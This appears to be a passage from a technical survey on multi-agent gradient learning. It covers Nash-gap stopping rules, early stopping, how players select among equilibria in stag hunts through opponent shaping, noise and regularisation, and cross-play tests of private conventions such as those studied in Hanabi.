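**Gradient size.** Near the saddle, the combined length of the two gradients falls from 3.36 to a minimum of 0.095 and then rises again. Stopping when it reaches 0.1 ends the run with a Nash gap of about 0.005, but a threshold of 0.05 never stops the run. Gradient dominance makes a small gradient a more reliable sign of a small Nash gap when every player sees the state, but with limited memory it may only mean that a player has reached a trap such as "always A". At the edge of the permitted range, the rule must also ignore the outward part of the gradient, or it will miss strict equilibria.

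**Change in the policies.** Measuring how much the policies change during training reveals cycles that the returns hide, but the result depends on how many steps separate the compared policies. In the pure rotation with steps of size 0.01, one turn takes about 628 steps, so policies saved 628 steps apart differ by only about 3% of their distance from the equilibrium, and learning appears to have almost settled. Comparing policies at several intervals avoids this. A shrinking learning rate also makes any policy look settled, and under partial observation some combinations of parameters change so slowly that a comparison over a short interval misses them.

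The Q-learning studies of pricing use a strict version of this rule. Calvano and colleagues, whose simulation Frick adopted, counted a run as finished when no firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Frick's firms choose randomised prices from a continuous range, so their policies never stop changing. Stable prices would not show that training had finished either, since the algorithms may still be improving their policies. Frick therefore ran every simulation for a fixed number of periods.

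The **Nash gap** is the only signal that measures the quantity of interest, but computing it takes a lot of work in large games. With Holeček and Lisý's procedure, one check of a two-player game takes 60,000 gradient steps. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a rule that needs less computation. It trains a deviating policy for each player for a limited time and adds up the estimated gains. If the total exceeds 0.05, training of the original policies continues for up to 25% more steps. This rule is a heuristic. Because the search is limited and the estimates are noisy, passing the check doesn't guarantee that the policies are near an equilibrium.

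Choosing the best of many saved policies also biases the measured gap downward. Suppose twenty saved policies all have a true gap of 0.3, and each search for deviations finds a random 50% to 100% of it. The smallest of the twenty measurements will be about 0.16, and it will belong to the policy for which the search did worst. Testing that policy again with newly trained deviators would reveal most of this error.

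More training can still help the players when the measured gap is small. In the matching game at the start of this section, the gap is just below 0.01 when both players choose almost at random. A rule that stops training once the gap is below 0.01 would end the run at once, with a payoff of about one half, although 22 more rounds would raise the payoff to 1.

### Early stopping as a regulariser

In single-player learning, stopping early often regularises a model, keeping it from fitting the noise in its training data. Parameters can't move far from their starting values in a short time, so stopping early works much like adding a penalty on distance from those values. For quadratic costs one can make this comparison exact, which shows when it fails in games.

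Suppose the pseudo-gradient is linear, and consider a displacement from equilibrium along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the players stop at time $t$, the remaining share of the displacement is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If each player instead pays a penalty of $1/(2t)$ times the squared distance from its starting parameters, the equilibrium of the penalised game leaves a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda t}.$$

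For a single player at a minimum, $\lambda$ is a positive real number. Both shares then start at 1 and fall steadily to zero, so stopping later is like weakening the penalty.

In the pure rotation, where $\lambda$ is imaginary, players who stop at time 10 are as far from the equilibrium as they were at the start, while the penalty would have brought them to a tenth of that distance. At the saddle, where $\lambda = -0.5$, both methods leave the players farther out than they began, and a penalty weaker than 0.5 no longer produces a stable result. Early stopping only ends learning sooner, so it can't replace the entropy bonus or the other penalties that change the direction of learning and make players spiral inwards.

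The step size has a related effect. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, showed that finite steps behave approximately like tiny steps on slightly different losses. For a single learner, the extra term in the loss penalises large gradients. In a two-player game, each player also gets an interaction term, which depends on how the other player's last update affects its loss, and whose effect varies with the game. In the pure rotation, this term pushes the players outward at a rate of half the step size, so larger steps make play less stable. With a step size of 0.1, the push over 100 steps gives a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, almost exactly the drift calculated above.

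Early stopping may still help in games with neural networks. Networks usually start out playing almost at random, so short training leaves them more random, somewhat as an entropy bonus does. It may also keep them from adapting too closely to the particular players they trained with. But there is almost no direct evidence for either benefit in partially observed general-sum games. A proper test would train gradient players in such a game, save their policies at many points, measure the Nash gap of each and repeat this over many runs. No published experiment seems to have done all of this. Frick's pricing study comes closest, but it used a different algorithm, saved policies at five points, tested one kind of deviation and had no hidden demand or costs. Holeček and Lisý measured the gap at several points under hidden information, but in two-player zero-sum games.

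## Which equilibrium the players reach

When a game has several equilibria, training for long enough doesn't determine which one the players reach. The two-state prisoner's dilemma had three stable outcomes, and in one linear-quadratic game either player could end up supplying most of the control effort. The Nash gap is zero at every equilibrium, good or bad, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

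### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hare hunter always earns 3, and a player who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more there than at the other one, as with stag here. Risk dominance concerns how much a player has at stake if the other does something unexpected. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, state the usual test for two players with two actions each. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each player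 would lose 1 by deviating from stag and 3 by deviating from hare, so the products are 1 and 9, and hare is risk-dominant.

In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against an opponent who plays each of the two actions half the time. Here that is hare, which earns 3 on average, while stag earns 2.

### How often gradient play reaches stag

Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of hunting stag. Player 1's return is $4pq + 3(1-p)$, so with tiny steps gradient play follows

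$$\dot p = 4q - 3, \qquad \dot q = 4p - 3.$$

The sum $p+q$ moves away from 1.5 at a rate proportional to its distance from 1.5, while the difference $p-q$ shrinks. The players therefore end at stag if $p+q$ starts above 1.5 and at hare if it starts below. If both probabilities start at random between 0 and 1, the starts that lead to stag form a triangle in a corner of the unit square with two sides of length ½. Its area is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, so one start in eight leads to stag.

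This share depends on the payoffs, on how the policies are parametrised and on where the players start:

| Joint stag pays | What gradient play adjusts | Starting probabilities | Share of starts that reach stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probabilities | Uniform | 12.5% |
| 5 | Probabilities | Uniform | 32% |
| 6 | Probabilities | Uniform | 50% |
| 12 | Probabilities | Uniform | 87.5% |
| 4 | Softmax inputs, natural gradient | Uniform | 16% |
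| 4 | Softmax inputs, plain gradient | Uniform | 20% |
| 4 | Probabilities | Near ½ (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.02% |

Stag becomes risk-dominant when its joint payoff passes 6, which is also when its basin passes half the square.

The parametrisation matters because a softmax policy that is almost deterministic changes slowly. Suppose player 1 starts by playing stag with probability 0.97 and player 2 with probability 0.4. If they adjust their probabilities directly, player 1 switches away from stag before player 2 switches to it. With softmax policies, player 1 hardly moves at first, so player 2 has time to switch and both end up playing stag.

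One can calculate the share exactly for the natural gradient, whose small-step limit is the replicator equation. The boundary between the two basins consists of paths that converge to the unstable mixed equilibrium, and *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) shows how to find such boundaries from quantities that stay constant along every path. In this stag hunt the boundary is the curve $p^3(1-p) = q^3(1-q)$, excluding the line $p = q$, and the area between it and the corner $p = q = 1$ is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac{3\pi}{16}$, about 16%.

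The comparison between the learning rules is an instance of a theorem by Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*. They proved that in symmetric two-player, two-action potential games, direct gradient steps reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. They also studied how bad the outcome is on average. If both players earn 1 for matching on one action and 10 for matching on the other, the worse equilibrium gives them a tenth of the better one's payoff, but direct gradient steps reach the better one from 98% of starts.

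Exact basin boundaries are rare in larger games. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a payoff-based test for starting points that are sure to reach a given equilibrium. The test finds the whole basin in two-action coordination games, but in general only part of it. The link between risk dominance and basin size weakens with more players. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* contains an example in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin.

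The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to neural networks, because their initial play is nearly random. Unless something else intervenes, gradient play from such a start ends at the hare equilibrium.

### Opponent shaping

In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced a method that takes the other players' learning into account, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to take a gradient step of size $\eta$, and asks how its own policy will affect that step. Its update direction becomes

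$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 \;+\; \eta \left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2\right)\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1.$$

The last factor is the direction in which player 1 would like player 2's policy to change. The matrix before it describes how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns.

In the stag hunt, player 1 gains $4p$ per unit of $q$, and raising $p$ makes stag more attractive to player 2 at a rate of 4. The correction is therefore $16\eta p$, which always pushes towards stag. If both players use it, stag wins whenever

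$$p + q > \frac{1.5}{1 + 4\eta}.$$

The share of random starts that reach stag rises from 12.5% to 28% with $\eta = 0.05$ and to 43% with $\eta = 0.1$.

Player 1 needs to know player 2's payoffs to compute the correction, so LOLA isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. It also looks only one step ahead and treats the other player as a plain gradient learner, which is wrong if both players use LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a second family of methods that avoids some of these problems. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping, an outer learner treats the other players' whole learning process as its environment and learns by trial and error how to influence it. A later version, Shaper, does this with a single recurrent network.

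Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, reduces shaping to a change in the advantages that an ordinary policy gradient method uses. In the form given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), player $i$ replaces its advantage at time $t$ with

$$A_i(t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_i(k)\Big) A_j(t).$$

The inner sum is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for player $i$. The player then becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit the others. If the game has gone worse than expected, it becomes less likely to do so. This is a form of reciprocity, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The method works with partial observation and more than two players.

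### Shaping first and removing the correction later

Most papers on shaping report returns, which leave it unclear whether the players have moved to a different equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) treats shaping as a way to choose a basin. The designer first picks a criterion, such as payoff dominance, that marks some stable equilibria as targets. The paper measures success by the probability that the players enter the region around a target from which the local theorem of Giannou and colleagues guarantees convergence.

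Their learning rule is Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues designed in 2021 for rapid adaptation. Each player looks ahead over a fixed number of learning steps by everybody and differentiates its final return with respect to its present policy. The result has three parts:

- the ordinary policy gradient $v$;
- an own-learning term $M^{\mathrm{own}}$, for the effect of a player's present policy on its own later updates;
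- a peer-learning term $M^{\mathrm{peer}}$, for the effect on the other players' later updates.

With step size $\alpha_n$ and shaping strength $\lambda_n$, the update without sampling noise is

$$\phi_{n+1} = \phi_n + \alpha_n\left[v(\phi_n) + \lambda_n\left(M^{\mathrm{own}}(\phi_n) + M^{\mathrm{peer}}(\phi_n)\right)\right].$$

At an equilibrium where the gradients vanish, a small change in a player's own later policy doesn't affect its return, so the own-learning term is zero. A small change in another player's policy usually does affect that return, so the peer term generally isn't zero and changes where learning stops.

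For example, suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, with $J_1 = y - \tfrac12 x^2$ and $J_2 = -\tfrac12(y-x)^2$. Player 2 wants to copy player 1, and player 1 benefits from a high $y$. The only Nash equilibrium is $(0,0)$. With a one-step correction of strength $\lambda$, player 1 also takes into account that player 2 will follow, and the players settle at $x = y = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ player 1 earns 0.375 instead of 0, but the Nash gap is 0.125, because player 1 would gain that much by returning to $x = 0$ if player 2 kept $y$ at 0.5.

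Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore use the correction only at the start. Once the players are expected to be in the right basin, the schedule sets $\lambda_n$ to zero or shrinks it fast enough that $\sum \alpha_n\lambda_n$ is finite. Ordinary gradient play then takes the players to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that they are inside the region at that point and stay there.

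Under a second theorem, the region with guaranteed convergence grows if the peer term pulls towards the target in every direction nearby. This result is weaker than it sounds because the guaranteed region may be much smaller than the true basin, and its centre also moves. The theorem also concerns equilibria at finite parameter values, whereas stag and hare are deterministic and lie at infinity for softmax policies like those in the experiments.

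The experiments in small games are clearer. On a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies in a stag hunt, 27.0% reached cooperation with ordinary gradients and 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Shcherbinin and colleagues count 72 starting points that reached cooperation only with shaping, and none that reached it only with ordinary gradients. The 72 points lie along the boundary of the region that reaches cooperation with ordinary gradients. The first peer correction pointed close to the direction of joint stag, with an average cosine of 0.83.

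They then removed the terms one at a time in the stag hunt and in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 runs each:

| Rule | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer term accounts for the gain in both games. In the stag hunt, increasing the shaping strength from 0 to 5 raised the cooperative share from about 30% to 63%. Ordinary gradient play with steps scaled up to the same size stayed at 27%, so larger updates don't explain the effect.

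The evidence for removing the correction is much weaker. Out of 80 stag hunt runs with each method, 33 reached cooperation when the correction stayed on, 34 when the schedule removed it, and 25 with ordinary gradients. A difference of one run doesn't show whether removal is necessary in practice.

The effect nearly disappears with neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained 25 runs of each method in several environments, using an approximation of the correction that takes less compute. The methods differed only in a cooking game in which two separated cooks must pass ingredients to each other. The peer-only method had the highest average return there, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent PPO, but nearly all of that average came from a single run with a return of 117. The median was zero for every method, and none of the 25 runs that removed the correction halfway learned the task. In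 a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

### Selection by noise

An older approach is to let players make occasional mistakes and study which outcomes they play most often in the long run. As the mistakes become ever rarer, play concentrates on certain outcomes, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

Under log-linear learning, described earlier, the player whose turn it is to revise chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the option's payoff and $\tau$ the noise. In a potential game with common function $\Phi$, the share of time the players spend at each outcome is then proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$. The stag hunt has $\Phi = 1$ at joint stag, 3 at joint hare and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ the players spend 55 times as long at hare as at stag, and with $\tau = 0.2$ about 22,000 times. They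 stay longer at hare because one player has to make a mistake that loses it 3 to leave, which is far less likely than the mistake that loses it 1 when leaving stag.

Small mistakes and random initial policies therefore both favour the risk-dominant equilibrium here. Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency of noisy independent learners among the cases where intuition from single-player learning fails.

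Other kinds of noise can favour other outcomes. Mohammadi and colleagues study large populations in which players meet at random and judge an uncertain payoff $R$ by

$$\frac1\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

instead of its average. A positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to good outcomes. With enough optimism the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and with enough pessimism on the one whose actions have the best worst case. In the stag hunt with rare random mistakes, the switch from hare to stag comes at $\beta \approx 0.61$. That takes a lot of optimism, since such a player values a coin toss between 4 and 0 as highly as a certain 3.

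One can also design the learning rule to favor certain outcomes. In a rule by Marden and colleagues, each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action and rarely experiments, while a discontent one acts at random. After anyone changes their action, a player with payoff $r$ (between 0 and 1) becomes content with probability $\epsilon^{1-r}$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, this probability is 63% for a payoff of 0.9 and 10% for a payoff of 0.5, so players stay longest at outcomes where everyone's payoff is high. The rule selects the outcomes with the highest total payoff, whether or not they are equilibria. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it would select mutual cooperation, even though either player would gain by defecting.

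*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends these rules from one-shot games to games with a changing state and a fixed number of steps. A critic estimates the value of each joint action to each player in every state at every step. The actor then runs the one-shot rule in that state, using the critic's values as payoffs. At the last step the values are the rewards, so the one-shot theory applies. Once play at that step settles, the values one step earlier settle too, and so on back to the first step. The choice of rule determines which policies are selected. Log-linear learning selects policies that maximise the common function of a Markov potential game, and Marden and colleagues' rule selects those with the highest total return. A third rule selects the best equilibrium in deterministic policies, if one exists.

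Zhang and colleagues tested this in a two-stage stag hunt. Players earn 3.75 each if both choose stag in both stages, and 2 each if both choose hare in both stages. Over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, log-linear learning moved towards hare, while Marden and colleagues' rule moved towards stag, as the theory predicts.

The framework requires every player to see the state and everybody's actions, and to store a value for each joint action. With ten players and four actions each, that is about a million values for every state and step. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

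### Selection by regularisation

A penalty or bonus can also make the equilibrium unique, which removes the question of which one the players reach, but that equilibrium isn't necessarily good.

Take the stag hunt with an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$. Each player then hunts stag with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4q-3)/\tau}},$$

and $q$ depends on $p$ in the same way. With a small bonus there are three solutions, one near stag, one near hare and one in between. Above $\tau \approx 0.28$ only the one near hare remains. A common practice is to start with a large bonus and lower it gradually. In this game the players would then follow a continuous path from almost random play to hare. Had joint stag paid more than 6, the same procedure would have led to stag. In the prisoner's dilemma with a changing state, too, the effect of the bonus depended on the payoffs.

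*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) gives conditions under which the designer keeps more control. The players share a common benefit and also have individual rewards, and the game has a concave common function $\Phi$. Adding a small, strictly concave regulariser $\lambda H$ to the common benefit leaves a single maximum, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The choice of $H$ determines which of the original equilibria this maximum is close to.

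In one example from Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, two players both earn $5 - |x_1 + x_2|$, so every pair with $x_1 = -x_2$ is an equilibrium. Subtracting $0.1(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ from this shared payoff makes $(0,0)$ its only maximum. But players who take turns switching to their best replies can still get stuck at $(4,-4)$, because the payoff has a kink there. The researchers propose a different algorithm that avoids this.

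The method works because $\Phi$ is concave, a condition that excludes the stag hunt. If $\Phi$ is concave, its maxima form one connected set, and the regulariser only has to select a point within it. In the stag hunt, stag and hare are separate local maxima. A weak regulariser leaves both in place, and one strong enough to remove either also changes the game considerably.

### Private conventions

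Hidden information adds equilibria that differ only in what signals mean. Suppose player 1 sees whether a prize is on the left or the right and can show player 2 a red or a blue light. Player 2 sees only the light and picks a side. "Red means left" and "red means right" both work perfectly. Let $x$ be how much likelier player 1 is to show red when the prize is on the left than when it is on the right, and $y$ how much likelier player 2 is to go left after red than after blue. The chance of success is

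$$\tfrac12(1 + xy).$$

If both players start with nearly random policies, gradient play leads to "red means left" when $x + y$ starts above zero and to "red means right" when it starts below. Tiny differences in the initial policies therefore determine which convention the players reach.

Each pair then does as well as possible and has a Nash gap of zero, but players from different runs often misunderstand each other. With four prizes and four lights there are 24 perfect codes, and two players with independently chosen codes understand each other one time in four on average, no better than guessing.

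Cross-play tests for this. Researchers train several groups separately, combine players from different groups, and compare their returns with those of the original groups. The best-known results come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues reported in 2020 that pairs trained together scored about 24 out of 25, but pairs drawn from separate runs of the same algorithm scored only about 2.5.

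Their remedy, other-play, trains each player with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game (the card colours in Hanabi) have been relabelled at random. Conventions that depend on a particular colour then fail during training, so the players learn conventions that treat all colours alike. In one of their toy games, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Players trained together settle on one of the nine, but two players trained separately this way match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play treats the nine levers as interchangeable and learns to pull the tenth, which earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

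In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score to about 15, and to about 22 when the players also learned to predict their own cards. Other-play requires knowing the game's symmetries, and Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can have several incompatible solutions. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced the same year, doesn't require knowing the symmetries. Each player interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had chosen them, so the players can't develop private meanings for their actions. For a given fixed policy the solution is unique, and in Hanabi separately trained players scored almost as well with each other as with their training partners.

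All of this concerns teams. When players have mixed interests, a mismatch can be worse, as when two cars both plan to yield, and the players may also prefer different conventions.

Groups of language models can have the same trouble without any training. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, model them as players with private histories and a shared public record. One model may divide up the work while another expects to debate and merge answers, an incoherent mix of two reasonable protocols. *DICE* adds an entropy term whose strength varies by player and state, and proves that the equilibrium is unique if this term outweighs the players' influence on one another. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the version that steers frozen models gained 4.3 percentage points on average over comparable methods, and the version that fine-tunes them gained 8.5. Xie and colleagues say that the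 uniqueness condition can be conservative for large models and use it mainly as a design principle, so the accuracy gains don't show that the models have only one equilibrium.

### Whether somebody should choose

Shcherbinin et al. and Zhang et al. think a designer should name the desired equilibrium and build the learning rule to reach it. That is reasonable for a robot team with one owner, but the designer still has to choose a criterion, which Shcherbinin et al. call a normative question that their method doesn't answer. Payoff dominance, total welfare, fairness and robustness can favor different equilibria. Payoff dominance also depends only on the players' payoffs. When firms set prices, for example, the best equilibrium for every firm may be one in which customers pay collusive prices.

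A designer may also control only one of the learners. The designer then needs to predict what the others will do, and a list of equilibria can mislead. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for one-shot games. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. The paper proves that in standard examples of congestion games, where players share resources such as roads, this measure is too pessimistic because the worst equilibria are saddles that learning almost never reaches. It also shows that the measure can be too optimistic in congestion games with very many small players. Ordinary learning rates can make play chaotic there, with an average cost $2^d$ times the optimum, where $d$ is the degree of the polynomial cost functions, while the bound at equilibrium grows more slowly than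 $d$.

They want measures based on learning dynamics instead. In the stag hunt, knowing that gradient play reaches stag from one start in eight is more useful than knowing that stag is an equilibrium. But the figure is 20% for softmax policies and almost zero for players who start near random play, so such a prediction holds only for a specific learning rule and distribution of starts. Nobody can yet calculate these figures for neural networks under partial observation.

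A more radical objection is that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target when there are many equilibria. Garrido-Merchán considers it an inadequate goal for learning in general-sum games. In a coordination game, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, one player's equilibrium strategy can be useless unless the other player plays the matching one.

The main alternatives to Nash equilibrium are correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their actions on a shared signal such as a traffic light, and a looser version called coarse correlated equilibrium. Simple learning rules reach coarse correlated equilibrium on average over time. But Piliouras and colleagues construct learning rules of this type that converge to play made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, which no sensible player would choose. These weaker equilibria are easier to reach than Nash equilibria but less informative.

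How much this matters depends on who will play together after training. If the trained group stays together, its Nash gap and returns describe it fairly well, and one can rerun training until it reaches a good equilibrium. But if its members will meet players from other runs or companies, those two figures don't measure the main risk, which only a test with unfamiliar partners will reveal.
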